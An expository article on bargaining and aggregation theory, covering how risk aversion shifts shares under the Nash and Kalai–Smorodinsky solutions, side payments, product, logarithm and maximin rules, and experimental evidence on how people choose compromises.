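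Diminishing returns reduce a person's share here, whereas under mutual worth they helped Bob take nearly everything from Alice. Bob already had his valuable first unit, so the rule magnified only the small gains that remained. The second person in this example starts with nothing, so the range includes the steep part of the curve. After the first fifth or so of the resource, further amounts add less to this person's normalised utility than they would to the other's.

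## How risk aversion changes shares in Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining

If two people divide a resource by relative utilitarianism, and one has utility √b for an amount b while the other's utility is linear, the first gets only a quarter of it. The bargaining solutions that John Nash proposed in 1950 and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 give the person with diminishing returns more than a quarter, but still less than half. Economists usually describe this by saying that risk aversion is a disadvantage in bargaining. That claim holds only under several conditions, and it isn't obvious that risk has much to do with it.

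### The two solutions

A two-person bargaining problem consists of the pairs of vNM utilities the two people can reach by agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery, and the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the utilities they get if they don't agree. Let m₁ and m₂ be the highest utility each person could get from an agreement the other would accept.

- Nash: choose the agreement that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), among those that leave nobody worse off than disagreement.
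- Kalai–Smorodinsky: choose the point on the Pareto frontier where (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂), so that both people get the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, writes both solutions in terms of these fractions. Nash's solution maximises their product, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximises the smaller one. The mutual worth rule adds fractions of the same kind, so the three rules differ mainly in how they combine them.

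Neither solution depends on the zero or unit chosen for anyone's utility scale. Suppose Ann and Carl stay at home if they can't agree on a city, which gives each of them 0. Bangkok again has the highest product of gains, and no lottery does better, so Nash's solution is Bangkok. But Ann would get 75% of her largest possible gain and Carl only 50% of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam, Carl's favourite, which gives each of them 60%. If we rewrite Ann's utilities as 4u + 1, staying at home becomes 1 and all her gains become four times as large. Every product of gains is also four times as large and every fraction stays the same, so neither solution changes.

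Nash proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: no other agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people get the same utility.
- Invariance: positive affine transformations of the utilities don't change the chosen agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that nobody chose doesn't change the outcome.

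Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth. Suppose two risk-neutral people can split a dollar, but one of them may not receive more than 60 cents. Nash's solution is still 50 cents each, because the cap removes only splits that they would not have chosen. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the capped person gets 37.5 cents and the other gets 62.5. Nakamura notes that critics of the fourth axiom think the outcome should change when removing possible agreements shifts bargaining power.

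Kalai and Smorodinsky replace one of Nash's axioms with a monotonicity axiom. If new agreements become possible and the first person's maximum stays the same, the second person must not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose disagreement gives both people 0 and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). Both solutions pick (0.75, 0.75). If the frontier then moves outwards to run straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second person drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though more has become possible for them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person about 0.77.

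Nakamura weakens the fourth axiom so that it applies only when removing agreements leaves each person's maximum unchanged. Together with standard axioms, the weaker axiom leads to a family of solutions with Nash's at one extreme and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at the other.

### Dividing one unit

Suppose an agent with linear utility and an agent with utility bʳ, where r is at most 1, bargain over one unit of a resource. The second agent gets b, the first gets 1 − b, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution maximises (1 − b)bʳ, or equivalently its logarithm, ln(1 − b) + r ln b. Setting the derivative to zero gives

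r/b = 1/(1 − b), so b = r/(1 + r).

With a square root, r is ½ and the concave agent gets a third.

Each agent could gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal utilities, 1 − b = bʳ. When r = 1/2, b is about 0.38. The sum of their normalised utilities, 1 − b + bʳ, is highest at b = r^(1/(1−r)). The table shows the second agent's share for other utility curves.

| Second agent's utility | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | Sum of normalised utilities |
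|---|---|---|---|
| b^0.9 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| √b | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| b^0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| b^0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The split that maximizes the sum of utilities is very sensitive to slight curvature. When both agents have linear utility, every split gives the same sum, so any curvature in one agent's utility determines which split is best. As r approaches 1, the concave agent's share approaches 0.37 rather than a half. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares change gradually.

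Nash's solution favours the linear agent because it maximises the product of the two agents' utilities. At an even split, moving 0.01 of the resource to the linear agent raises its utility by 2%, from 0.5 to 0.51, and lowers the concave agent's by only about 1%, so the product rises. Further transfers raise the product until the two percentages are equal. This happens when the concave agent has a third of the resource, where moving another 0.01 would change each agent's utility by 1.5%.

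These percentages also measure how much risk each agent would take to get more. At the even split, the linear agent would accept almost a 2% risk that the talks collapse to get an extra 0.01, and the concave agent would accept just under 1%. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) describes a definition of Nash's solution, due to Ariel Rubinstein and colleagues, that uses this kind of risk. An agreement qualifies if, whenever one person would risk a breakdown to get something else, the other would run the same risk to keep the agreement. The even split fails this test because the linear agent would take a bigger risk to get more than the concave agent would take to keep the split.

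A rule that adds up normalised utilities gives each bit of the resource to the agent whose normalised utility has the steeper slope. In Wei Dai's example, Bob's slope stayed above Alice's until he wanted no more. Here the concave agent's slope at a share of b is 1/(2√b), which is higher than the linear agent's slope of 1 only until the concave agent has a quarter of the resource. Nash's solution also divides each slope by the agent's gain so far, which gives 1/(2b) for the concave agent and 1/(1 − b) for the linear one.

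### The general theorem

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the pattern extends beyond square-root utilities and opponents with linear utility. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the result in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. Suppose the bargainers divide a resource, have concave utilities, and get their worst outcome if they disagree. If we replace a bargainer with utility u₀ by someone more risk averse, with utility u = φ(u₀) for some increasing and strictly concave function φ, any such opponent gets more under both solutions.

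We normalize each utility to 0 at disagreement and 1 for the whole resource. Because φ is strictly concave and fixed at these endpoints, u is higher than u₀ for every share in between. At the old Kalai–Smorodinsky split, the new bargainer therefore has a larger fraction of their maximum utility than the opponent has, and must give up some of the resource to make the fractions equal again. For Nash's solution, we compare each utility's slope divided by its level. A strictly concave curve that starts at the origin is flatter at each later point than the straight line from the origin to that point, so φ′(u₀) is less than φ(u₀)/u₀. This makes u′/u less than u₀′/u₀ at the old split, so moving some of the resource to the opponent raises the product of the utilities.

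Since φ is a non-linear rescaling, the theorem also implies that if an arbitrator mistakenly takes the square root of one person's vNM utilities, that person gets a smaller share.

The condition that u be more risk averse covers every possible gamble, and Rausser and Simon show that the result fails if we exempt gambles with very bad outcomes. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 0.9 from the first 5% of the resource and the remaining 0.1, at an even rate, from the other 95%. This agent is risk neutral about gambles between amounts above 5%, while an agent with utility √b is risk averse about all of them. Yet against an opponent with linear utility, the first agent gets 5% under Nash's solution and 9.5% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, while the second gets 33% and 38%. Rausser and Simon use a similar curve to describe someone who desperately wants a deal but hardly cares which one. They find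 that in Nash's solution, caution about bad outcomes weakens a bargainer, but caution about gambles between good outcomes has no particular effect.

### Two convex agents

If r is greater than 1, the formula r/(1 + r) no longer gives the Nash solution. With r = 2, it would give the convex agent two thirds of the resource, for a utility of 4/9, and the linear agent one third, for a utility of 1/3. Both would prefer a coin flip for the whole unit, which gives each an expected utility of 1/2.

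The same thing happens when both agents have convex utility functions. If their utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, any sure division that gives something to both agents produces utilities that add up to less than 1, because a convex curve lies below the straight line between its ends. If each has utility b², for example, an even split is worth 0.25 to each. A lottery for the whole unit produces expected utilities that add up to 1, so only such lotteries are efficient. The frontier is therefore a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both solutions pick its midpoint, a fair coin flip. Volij and Winter note that this holds for Nash's solution however much the agents like risk. An agent with utility b¹⁰ and an agent with utility b² each get a half chance of the whole unit.

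### Agreements that might turn out worse than disagreement

The theorem assumed that agreement is safe and that disagreement is the worst possible outcome. Roth and Uriel Rothblum found in 1982 that risk aversion can be an advantage when these assumptions do not hold. Roth (1986) writes in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that Nash's solution and a broad class of other models predict that risk aversion hurts a bargainer except when the possible agreements carry some chance of an outcome worse than disagreement.

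For example, two people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Someone with p% of the tickets has a p% chance of winning $16 and otherwise gets $4. If they don't agree, each gets $5 for certain. One person's utility is linear in money and the other's is the square root of the amount received. If we set the utility of $4 at 0 and $16 at 1 for each person, the sure $5 is worth 0.083 to the first and 0.118 to the second. Disagreement is therefore less bad for the risk-averse person, who needs more tickets to accept the gamble. Nash's solution gives this person 51.7% of the tickets.

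If we keep the same utility functions but swap two of the amounts, so that the losing prize is $5 and disagreement gives each person $4, then agreement is always better than disagreement. The difference between $4 and $5 still matters more to the risk-averse person, but it now makes them keener to settle, and their share falls to 47.9%.

### Is it really about risk?

Volij and Winter object to the usual interpretation of the theorem. When two risk-averse people divide a dollar, Nash's solution is a sure division even if lotteries are allowed. The shares depend on both people's attitudes to risk, although neither person bears any. With two risk lovers, the outcome is a gamble, but how much they like gambling does not affect it. Roth had explained the first result by "strategic risk", each bargainer's uncertainty about what the other will do and hence whether they will agree. Volij and Winter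 reply that this uncertainty is not part of Nash's model.

Critics of expected utility theory object that it uses one curve to describe both a person's attitude to risk and how much extra money is worth to them. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice separates the two by making value linear in money and applying the curve to probabilities. A sure amount x is worth x, and a probability p of getting one unit is worth g(p), where g rises from 0 to 1 as p does. The agent is risk averse if g is convex. For example, if g(p) = p², a 50% chance of one unit is worth the same as a sure quarter of a unit.

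When Volij and Winter apply Nash's solution to such agents, two risk-averse bargainers split the unit evenly, however risk averse they are. Two risk lovers hold a lottery for the whole unit, and the one who likes risk more gets the smaller chance of winning. Suppose one agent values a chance p at √p and the other is risk neutral. The product √p(1 − p) is highest at p = ⅓. The agent with the square root gets a third, as in the earlier calculation with amounts, but here that agent is the one who likes risk. In both theories, the agent who gets less is the one whose benefit comes mostly from the first part of a gain.

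The objection is weaker when negotiations could break down. Volij and Winter consider a game in which the bargainers take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a fixed chance that the talks end and both get nothing. A Yaari agent with g(p) = p² then behaves exactly like someone who maximises expected utility with utility √x. Risk aversion lowers this agent's share again, because turning down an offer is now a gamble. If rejection only causes delay, and the agents are impatient, the results match those of Nash's solution under Yaari's theory. So whether risk aversion is a handicap depends on what happens between offers, which neither Nash's nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution describes. Osborne similarly notes that a more risk-averse person may bargain more cautiously, but that this also changes the opponent's behaviour, so the overall effect is unclear without more detail about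 the negotiation.

### What bargainers do in experiments

Suppose two people divide 50 chips, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning $1. If one person's chips now give a 2% chance each, that person's utility doubles for every division, but any solution that satisfies affine invariance must still divide the chips the same way. As Volij and Winter observe, this is a real change in the stakes, although the usual argument for the axiom is only that the units of utility are arbitrary.

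People don't bargain as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predict when they know what each player's share is worth in money. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, review a 1975 experiment in which Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had 30 pairs of students bargain face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it evenly. Another ten divided 60 chips worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. If utility is linear in such small sums, both solutions give each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each got 40 cents.

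Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment avoided the objection that players' utilities might not be linear in money by having students bargain over lottery tickets. Each player could win only one prize and otherwise got nothing, so a player's utility, scaled from 0 to 1, equaled the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. When one prize was $1.25 and the other $3.75, players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 67% of the tickets on average, less than the 75% needed to equalize expected winnings.

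In their 1982 experiment, players bargained over chips anonymously by computer. Only seven of the 184 games ended without agreement. In some games the players divided 100 chips. In others, player 1 could get at most 150 chips and lost two for each chip given to player 2. Player 1's chips were worth one cent each, and player 2's were worth either one cent or three. The table shows how many more chips player 1 got than player 2, on average, in games with no further restrictions.

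| Information and value of chips | One-for-one trade-off | Two-for-one trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Both values known, equal | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Own value known, equal | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Both values known, unequal | 35.4 | 44.8 |
| Own value known, unequal | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Prediction of both solutions | 0 | 37.5 |

Players who knew only the value of their own chips tended to divide the chips equally, even when both could see the two-for-one trade-off. Those who knew both values moved towards equal money when the values differed. The third row is close to the prediction in the last column only because the players went part of the way towards equal money, which would have meant a difference of 60 chips. These results are strong evidence against invariance as a description of how people bargain. They are weaker evidence against using it in an arbitration rule, because the axiom is meant for cases where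 we know only the utilities, and these players could also compare chips or money.

The experiments also bear on the axiom that separates the two solutions. In 1975 Nydegger and Owen capped one player at 60 cents, and all ten pairs still split the dollar evenly, as Nash's solution predicts but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not. Roth and Malouf also report 19 games in which the players could share up to 90% of the lottery tickets, with player 2 limited to 40%. Nash's solution gives player 1 50% and player 2 40%, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 62% and 28%. Ten pairs chose the Nash division and none chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. Roth and Malouf attribute such results to a preference for outcomes as equal as efficiency allows, which leads to the Nash division here even if the players don't maximize the product of their utilities.

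Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, tested the predictions about risk in three experiments. They first measured each participant's risk aversion with choices such as $5 for certain or a lottery between $16 and $4. They then paired participants with high risk aversion with those with low risk aversion. Each pair bargained over lottery tickets in two games, one where disagreement paid more than the losing prize and one where it paid less. The theory predicts that the more risk-averse player will do better in the first game than in the second. The results supported this only modestly.

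Focal points, agreements that stand out as obvious, had larger effects than risk aversion. Roth describes an earlier experiment in which one player could win $20 and the other $5. When the $5 player knew only their own prize, agreements clustered around an even split of the tickets. When that player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 20% for the $20 player and 80% for the $5 player, which gives both the same expected winnings. Utility theory predicts no difference between these cases. However, the comparison with risk aversion is only limited evidence against the theory, which also predicts that risk aversion has small effects for sums like these. In the example with prizes of $16 and $4, going from one game to the other changed the risk-averse person's share by less than four percentage points.

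Dickinson points out in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* that optimism can hide risk aversion. Suppose disagreement leads to an even chance of 100 or 200. Someone with square-root utility would accept as little as about 146, but if they thought the chance of 200 was 54%, they would hold out for about 150, as would a risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs. Dickinson measured both traits and found some evidence that risk aversion lowered people's payoffs, but optimism had a larger effect on their behaviour.

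In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) had players negotiate a fixed payment for one of them, while the other got whatever was left of a random total. The players who bore the risk obtained a premium for it, sometimes large enough that they did better than they would have with a safe total. This agrees with the exception for risky agreements, but the less risk-averse players benefited most, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

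### Side payments

The two solutions agree if the bargainers can also pay each other in something they both value linearly. A forum post, *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, uses the example of 100 tokens that Alice can exchange for one cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, and get nothing without an agreement, both solutions give them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. Both could do far better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. With such payments, they can divide $1 billion however they like, so the Pareto frontier is a straight line along which one person gains each dollar the other gives up. Both solutions then give each of them $500 million.

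Some readers doubted that Alice should get half. One wrote that a purely rational Alice shouldn't expect more than $1, the most she could have made from the tokens herself. The post's author answered that the $1 billion exists only if both agree, so their positions are symmetric. The split depends heavily on the disagreement point. If each already owned 50 tokens, Bob would have $500 million without Alice's help, and an equal split of the remaining gain would give her about $250 million.

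Side payments also change the effect of curvature. If 1 − b and √b in the one-unit example are now the monetary values of the agents' shares, and both agents value money linearly and have enough of it, they can first choose the division that maximises the total, 1 − b + √b, and then share that total. It is highest at b = ¼, where it is 1.25, so each agent gains 0.625 under both solutions. The concave agent receives a quarter of the resource and a payment of 0.125. Its share of the resource is smaller than under either solution without payments, but the payment makes up for this. The agent's curvature still determines how the resource is divided, but no longer puts it at a disadvantage in dividing the gains.

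With side payments, the height of the utility curve matters too. If the concave agent's share is worth 4√b in money, the total is highest when that agent takes the whole unit, and it then pays the other agent 2. Without side payments, multiplying its utility by 4 would have had no effect, and it would still get a third under Nash's solution. Invariance still holds, because multiplying an agent's utility for everything, including money, changes nothing. The factor of 4 matters here because it raises the value of the share in money, which serves as a common unit.

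The frontier is flat only if both agents value the payments linearly over the whole range they might need. Money may not meet this condition when the sums are large, since most people are risk averse about them. The post also considers compensating agents with influence, as in Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning, where one AI system serves several people with different beliefs. The system maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights shift towards those whose predictions prove more accurate, as though they had bet with each other. But the value of extra influence is rarely constant because, as with Ann and Carl's trip, added weight may have no effect until it is enough to change the decision.

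## Products, logarithms and minimums as deliberate non-linear aggregation

Adjusting the weights in a sum is a crude way to reach a compromise. When two agents with linear utility divide a resource, either one gets everything or all divisions tie. If the agents instead maximize a weighted product, with weights w and 1 − w and shares b and 1 − b, the product is bʷ(1 − b)^(1−w), which is highest when b = w. An agent with 60% of the weight gets 60% of the resource, and a small change in weight changes the division only slightly.

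Multiplying agents' utilities appeals to people who want a rule that agents would accept voluntarily. When two agents can't both get what they want, such as when one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, an equally weighted product favours a fair coin flip over either outcome for certain, which violates independence.

### Two opposite utility monsters

Scott Garrabrant argues for multiplying utilities in a series of forum posts that includes *The Geometric Expectation*. The argument starts with Harsanyi's impartial observer, who is behind a veil of ignorance and has some chance of being each member of the group. A utilitarian in this position maximises the average of the members' expected utilities, weighted by those chances. An egalitarian, as Garrabrant uses the word, maximises the expected utility of the worst-off member.

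Both rules depend heavily on the units, which Garrabrant illustrates with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gains enormous utility from every cookie, so a group that adds utilities spends nearly everything on cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises more than a tiny fraction of a unit above zero. A group that maximises the lowest utility spends nearly everything on Oscar, provided it can easily raise everyone else above his level.

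The same agent can be either kind of monster. Suppose Alice and Bob divide one unit, Alice's utility is her share, and both get a utility of 0 without a deal. The table shows how much Bob gets if we write his utility for a share b in different units.

| Bob's utility | Highest sum | Highest minimum | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000b | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| b | any share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001b | 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

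The even split has the highest product whatever the units because, as with Ann's utilities, a change of unit multiplies every product by the same factor. The group is right to ignore this factor if 1,000b is only another way of writing b, but it also ignores the factor if Bob really gains a thousand times as much as Alice. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that we can't tell from standardised utilities whether an agent has more at stake or just uses bigger numbers.

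Garrabrant also compares the information each rule requires. The sum requires the chance of being each person and a unit for each person's utility. The minimum requires a unit and a zero point for each person's utility, and the product requires the chances and the zero points. Garrabrant considers the units the hardest of the three to find, so the product, which doesn't require them, is the easiest rule to apply.

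If the group can use lotteries and can give everyone a positive utility at the same time, we can choose units for each person's utility so that the outcome with the highest product also has the highest sum and the highest minimum. For two bargainers with utilities 1 − b and √b, the product is highest at b = ⅓. If we choose units that give each of them a utility of 1 there, their utilities become 1.5(1 − b) and √(3b), and the sum and the minimum are also highest at b = ⅓.

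This always works because, when u is 1, a tiny change in u changes ln u by the same amount. Suppose everyone has a utility of 1 at the outcome with the highest product, and some other option has a higher average utility. Mixing in a small chance of that option would raise the average utility and therefore the average logarithm. But the average logarithm is already at its maximum, because it is highest where the product is highest. So no option has an average above 1, and none can give everyone more than 1.

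This doesn't work for every outcome. If we choose units that give both bargainers a utility of 1 at an even split, the sum is highest when the concave agent gets only an eighth. (With three or more people, several outcomes may qualify unless we also require everyone to end up with the same utility.) The argument should therefore appeal to someone who is torn between maximizing the sum and maximizing the minimum and has no way to compare people's utilities. It gives someone who already knows the right units much less reason to use the product, though Garrabrant thinks they might still prefer it for fairness.

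### Adding logarithms, and the weights this implies

A weighted geometric average is a weighted product whose exponents sum to 1, so maximising it means maximising the weighted average of the utilities' logarithms. For two equally weighted agents, the geometric average is the square root of the product of their utilities. *The Geometric Expectation* finds the same formula in Kelly betting, which sets stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

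Nash's solution measures utilities from the disagreement point, so it maximises

ln(u₁ − d₁) + ln(u₂ − d₂).

The slope of ln x is 1/x, so an agent's marginal weight is 1/(u − d), one over the agent's gain above the disagreement point. For the colleagues who gain 9 and 1, the weights are 1/9 and 1. These have the same ratio as the weights of 1 and 9 in the product itself, and only the ratio affects the choice.

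We can also work backwards from an outcome to the weights. Suppose that, near some point on the Pareto frontier, raising Alice's utility by a small amount lowers Bob's by three times as much. A weighted sum can be maximized at this point only if Alice's weight is three times Bob's, since otherwise a small move along the frontier would raise the total. In a weighted product, an agent's marginal weight is proportional to its exponent divided by its gain. To find the exponents that make the product largest at the same point, we multiply each agent's weight in the sum by that agent's gain, then scale the results to add up to 1.

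For the bargainers with utilities 1 − b and √b, a small increase in the concave agent's utility lowers the linear agent's utility by 2√b times that amount. The table shows the weights that four divisions imply.

| Division | Concave agent's share | Concave agent's weight in a sum (linear agent's is 1) | Concave agent's exponent in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
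| Nash | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.67 |

If the group can use lotteries, such weights exist for any point on the frontier where everybody gains. Their existence is therefore no evidence that the outcome is fair, or that anyone used them to choose it.

At a corner of the frontier, the same option has the highest weighted sum for a range of weights. Bangkok has the highest sum whenever Ann's weight is between ⅔ and 2 times Carl's. If they would otherwise stay at home, Ann gains 0.75 from Bangkok and Carl gains 0.5. When the logarithms of these gains are added, each person's marginal weight is inversely proportional to their gain, so Ann's is exactly ⅔ of Carl's. On a straight frontier, all points maximize a sum with the same weights, but the exponents needed to maximize a product differ from point to point.

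The implied weights also change with the available options. Peitler and Schlag note that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's can be interpreted as the favourite outcome of a group whose preferences satisfy the vNM axioms. The post *unpacking geometric rationality*, which re-examines Garrabrant's ideas, discusses a married couple deciding where to live. Suppose the husband's utilities are 1 for Atlanta, 2 for Boston and 9 for San Francisco, and the wife's are 3, 2 and 2. If they can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, the products of their utilities are 3 and 4, so they choose Boston.

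Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the husband will get a job in San Francisco, and the couple must plan where to go if he doesn't. Planning on Atlanta gives him an expected utility of 7.4 and her 2.2, for a product of 16.3. Planning on Boston gives him 7.6 and her 2, for a product of 15.2. They now prefer Atlanta, because his good prospects reduce the weight the product gives to his further gains. The post's author calls this wisdom. But the couple have to keep to their plan if the job falls through. If they recalculated without San Francisco, they would want Boston again and might pay to switch.

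### The cost of needing a zero

Suppose Alice and Bob have linear utilities and divide one unit, with b for Bob and 1 − b for Alice. If disagreement gives both of them 0, the product b(1 − b) is highest at an even split. If we lower Bob's disagreement utility to −1, the product becomes

(b + 1)(1 − b) = 1 − b²,

which is highest when b is 0. Bob's share falls from one half to nothing, although both agents value every division exactly as they did before. A sum of their utilities would not have changed.

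At an even split, Bob is now 1.5 above his disagreement utility and Alice is 0.5 above hers, so her marginal weight is three times his. Moving the resource to Alice brings their gains closer together until she has all of it and the gains are equal, so she gets everything. In general, if Bob's disagreement utility is d, between −1 and 1, he gets (1 + d)/2.

If Bob would really lose as much from disagreement as he would gain from the whole resource, he has a strong reason to settle. The result is then a plausible prediction of how he would bargain, but it is harder to defend as a fair division, because Bob gets less on the grounds that he would suffer more without a deal. If an analyst picked −1 for convenience, Bob loses his half because of an arbitrary number.

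Where zero is set matters just as much when one person averages over gambles. A commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* considered a coin flip that pays either 1 cent or $100. The geometric average is $1. But if someone with $1,000 averages their total wealth after each result, they get $1,048.81, so the flip is worth $48.81 to them, close to its ordinary average of about $50. Another commenter suggested making utilities positive by adding a constant, which is always possible if they are bounded. A reply said that the best option then depends on the constant.

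Multiplication can also rank an option that leaves two agents worse off than disagreement above one that benefits them both. If the first option makes them 2 and 3 units worse off, the product is (−2) × (−3) = 6, which beats the 4 from an option that makes each of them 2 units better off. The group therefore has to discard any option that leaves someone worse off than disagreement before multiplying.

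With three or more agents, it may not be clear what disagreement means. *unpacking geometric rationality* points out that two of them might keep cooperating without the third, and sets the problem aside by assuming that all cooperation ends. This assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose three agents with linear utility divide one unit by maximizing the product of their gains. If they would all get nothing without an agreement, each gets a third. But if the first two could secure 0.3 each without the third, they get about 0.43 each and the third gets about 0.13.

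The post also shows that the result depends on how agents are grouped. Suppose two societies each score an option by multiplying their members' gains, and then bargain with each other. Without a deal, the first society scores 4 and the second scores 1. One joint project would give them scores of 5 and 8, and another would give them 6 and 6. If all the members bargained as a single group, they would pick the first project, 40 to 36. But if the societies bargain with each other, they multiply their gains over the no-deal scores, and the second project wins, 10 to 7. Sums don't have this problem, because subtracting the no-deal scores lowers every option's total by the same amount.

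### Minimums and softer versions

Sums, products and minimums all belong to one family of rules, which Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, take from the economist Hervé Moulin. In its usual form, the group adds up

u^(1−α)/(1−α)

for all the agents, or ln u when α is 1. An agent's marginal weight is then 1/u^α. The rule is the plain sum when α is 0 and the product when α is 1, and as α grows it approaches maximin, which maximises the lowest utility. For the colleagues with utilities of 9 and 1, increasing α from 1 to 2 raises the worse-off one's relative weight from 9 to 81. For the bargainers with utilities 1 − b and √b, it raises the concave agent's share from 0.33 to 0.35, and maximin would give that agent 0.38.

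Maximin ignores gains to anyone who isn't worst off, as *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes in a comparison of aggregation rules. It ranks utilities of 1 and 100 equal to utilities of 1 and 1, and ranks 1.01 each above both. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of maximin, but applied it to primary social goods, such as income and liberties, rather than to utility. According to *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, Rawls's argument for maximin isn't compelling, but it shows that the plain sum is only one of many functions that we might be morally required to maximise. That seems a fair assessment of the whole family, since the formula doesn't determine what α should be.

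Maximin also requires a common utility scale. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) constructs one for two Roman consuls who disagree about policy. A consul's utility for a policy is the proportion of possible policies he ranks below it, and a compromise is a policy that maximises the lower of the two utilities. Because this uses only each consul's ranking, even a non-linear rescaling of his original utilities has no effect. Among Ann and Carl's three cities, the compromise would be Bangkok, whether Ann's original utility for it was 0.75 or 0.1. The drawback is that the utilities depend on which policies are listed and how finely we divide them.

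Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose a softer version of maximin for balancing several objectives within one AI system. An objective might represent a moral theory, a person's preferences or a safety constraint. They explain that strict maximin could make a system with dozens of objectives do nothing, because almost any action scores below 0 on at least one objective, while inaction scores 0 on all of them.

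Their alternative is to transform each objective's value x and add up the results. The function that performed best in their tests is

- ln(x + 1) if x is positive;
- 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Each additional unit of gain adds less to the total, while each additional unit of loss subtracts rapidly more. An action that scores 5 on a performance objective and −1 on a safety objective has a total of 1.79 − 1.72 = 0.07, so it ranks slightly above doing nothing. If the safety score is −2, the total is −4.6 and the action is rejected. Strict maximin would reject both actions, and a plain sum would accept both.

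Smith and colleagues tested several such functions in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent can reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by walking around them. It loses 10 points for leaving a door open, and the researchers wanted it to take the 8-move route. Across the four environments, the function above learned faster than an existing method that first brings the safety objective up to a threshold.

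The function has a fixed zero, which lets the system compare every action with doing nothing, but the total still depends on the units. If we multiply the scores of 5 and −1 by ten, the total falls from 0.07 to about −22,000. The researchers tested this effect by multiplying each reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. They applied the functions to the system's estimates of total future reward rather than to each reward. This resembles taking square roots of expected utilities rather than of the utilities of particular outcomes.

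### What people choose as a compromise

Moore and colleagues asked American adults to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would affect three equally large groups, for example by lowering the cost of a medical visit or adding years of life. In one scenario, the first proposal would save the groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second would save them $1, $101 and $101, and the third would save each group $51. The second proposal has the highest sum, at $203 compared with $153 for the third, but the third has by far the highest product.

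The main scenarios used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101. In 162 of 19,657 such scenarios (0.8%), the proposal with the highest sum was different from the one with the highest product, and the study tested 18 of those. When the researchers drew amounts at random from 1 to 101, the two proposals differed about 17% of the time. Some participants saw bar charts in which the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area, and some saw boxes in which the proposal with the highest product had the largest volume. Others saw both charts or only the numbers. Each condition produced 216 responses to scenarios where the two proposals differed and 132 to scenarios where they were the same.

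| Charts shown | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Remaining proposal | Shared choice when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Participants clearly preferred the proposal that the product favoured. Support for it was highest among those who saw the area chart, so the charts didn't simply steer participants towards the rule they depicted. The results without charts are less reliable, because participants picked the proposal that both rules favoured in only 42% of those responses, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

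The product also did better than maximin. It outperformed a sum with a penalty for inequality at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed. Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues review found that people prefer maximising the total to maximising the minimum. These results suggest that people want a compromise to reflect both the total and its distribution.

These results are weaker evidence about how to combine vNM utilities, because participants compared dollars, minutes, days and years. If the benefit of a saving is its square root, the third proposal also has the higher sum of benefits, 21.4 to 21.1. Someone who adds utilities but thinks the first dollars saved matter most would therefore give the same answer as someone who multiplies dollars.

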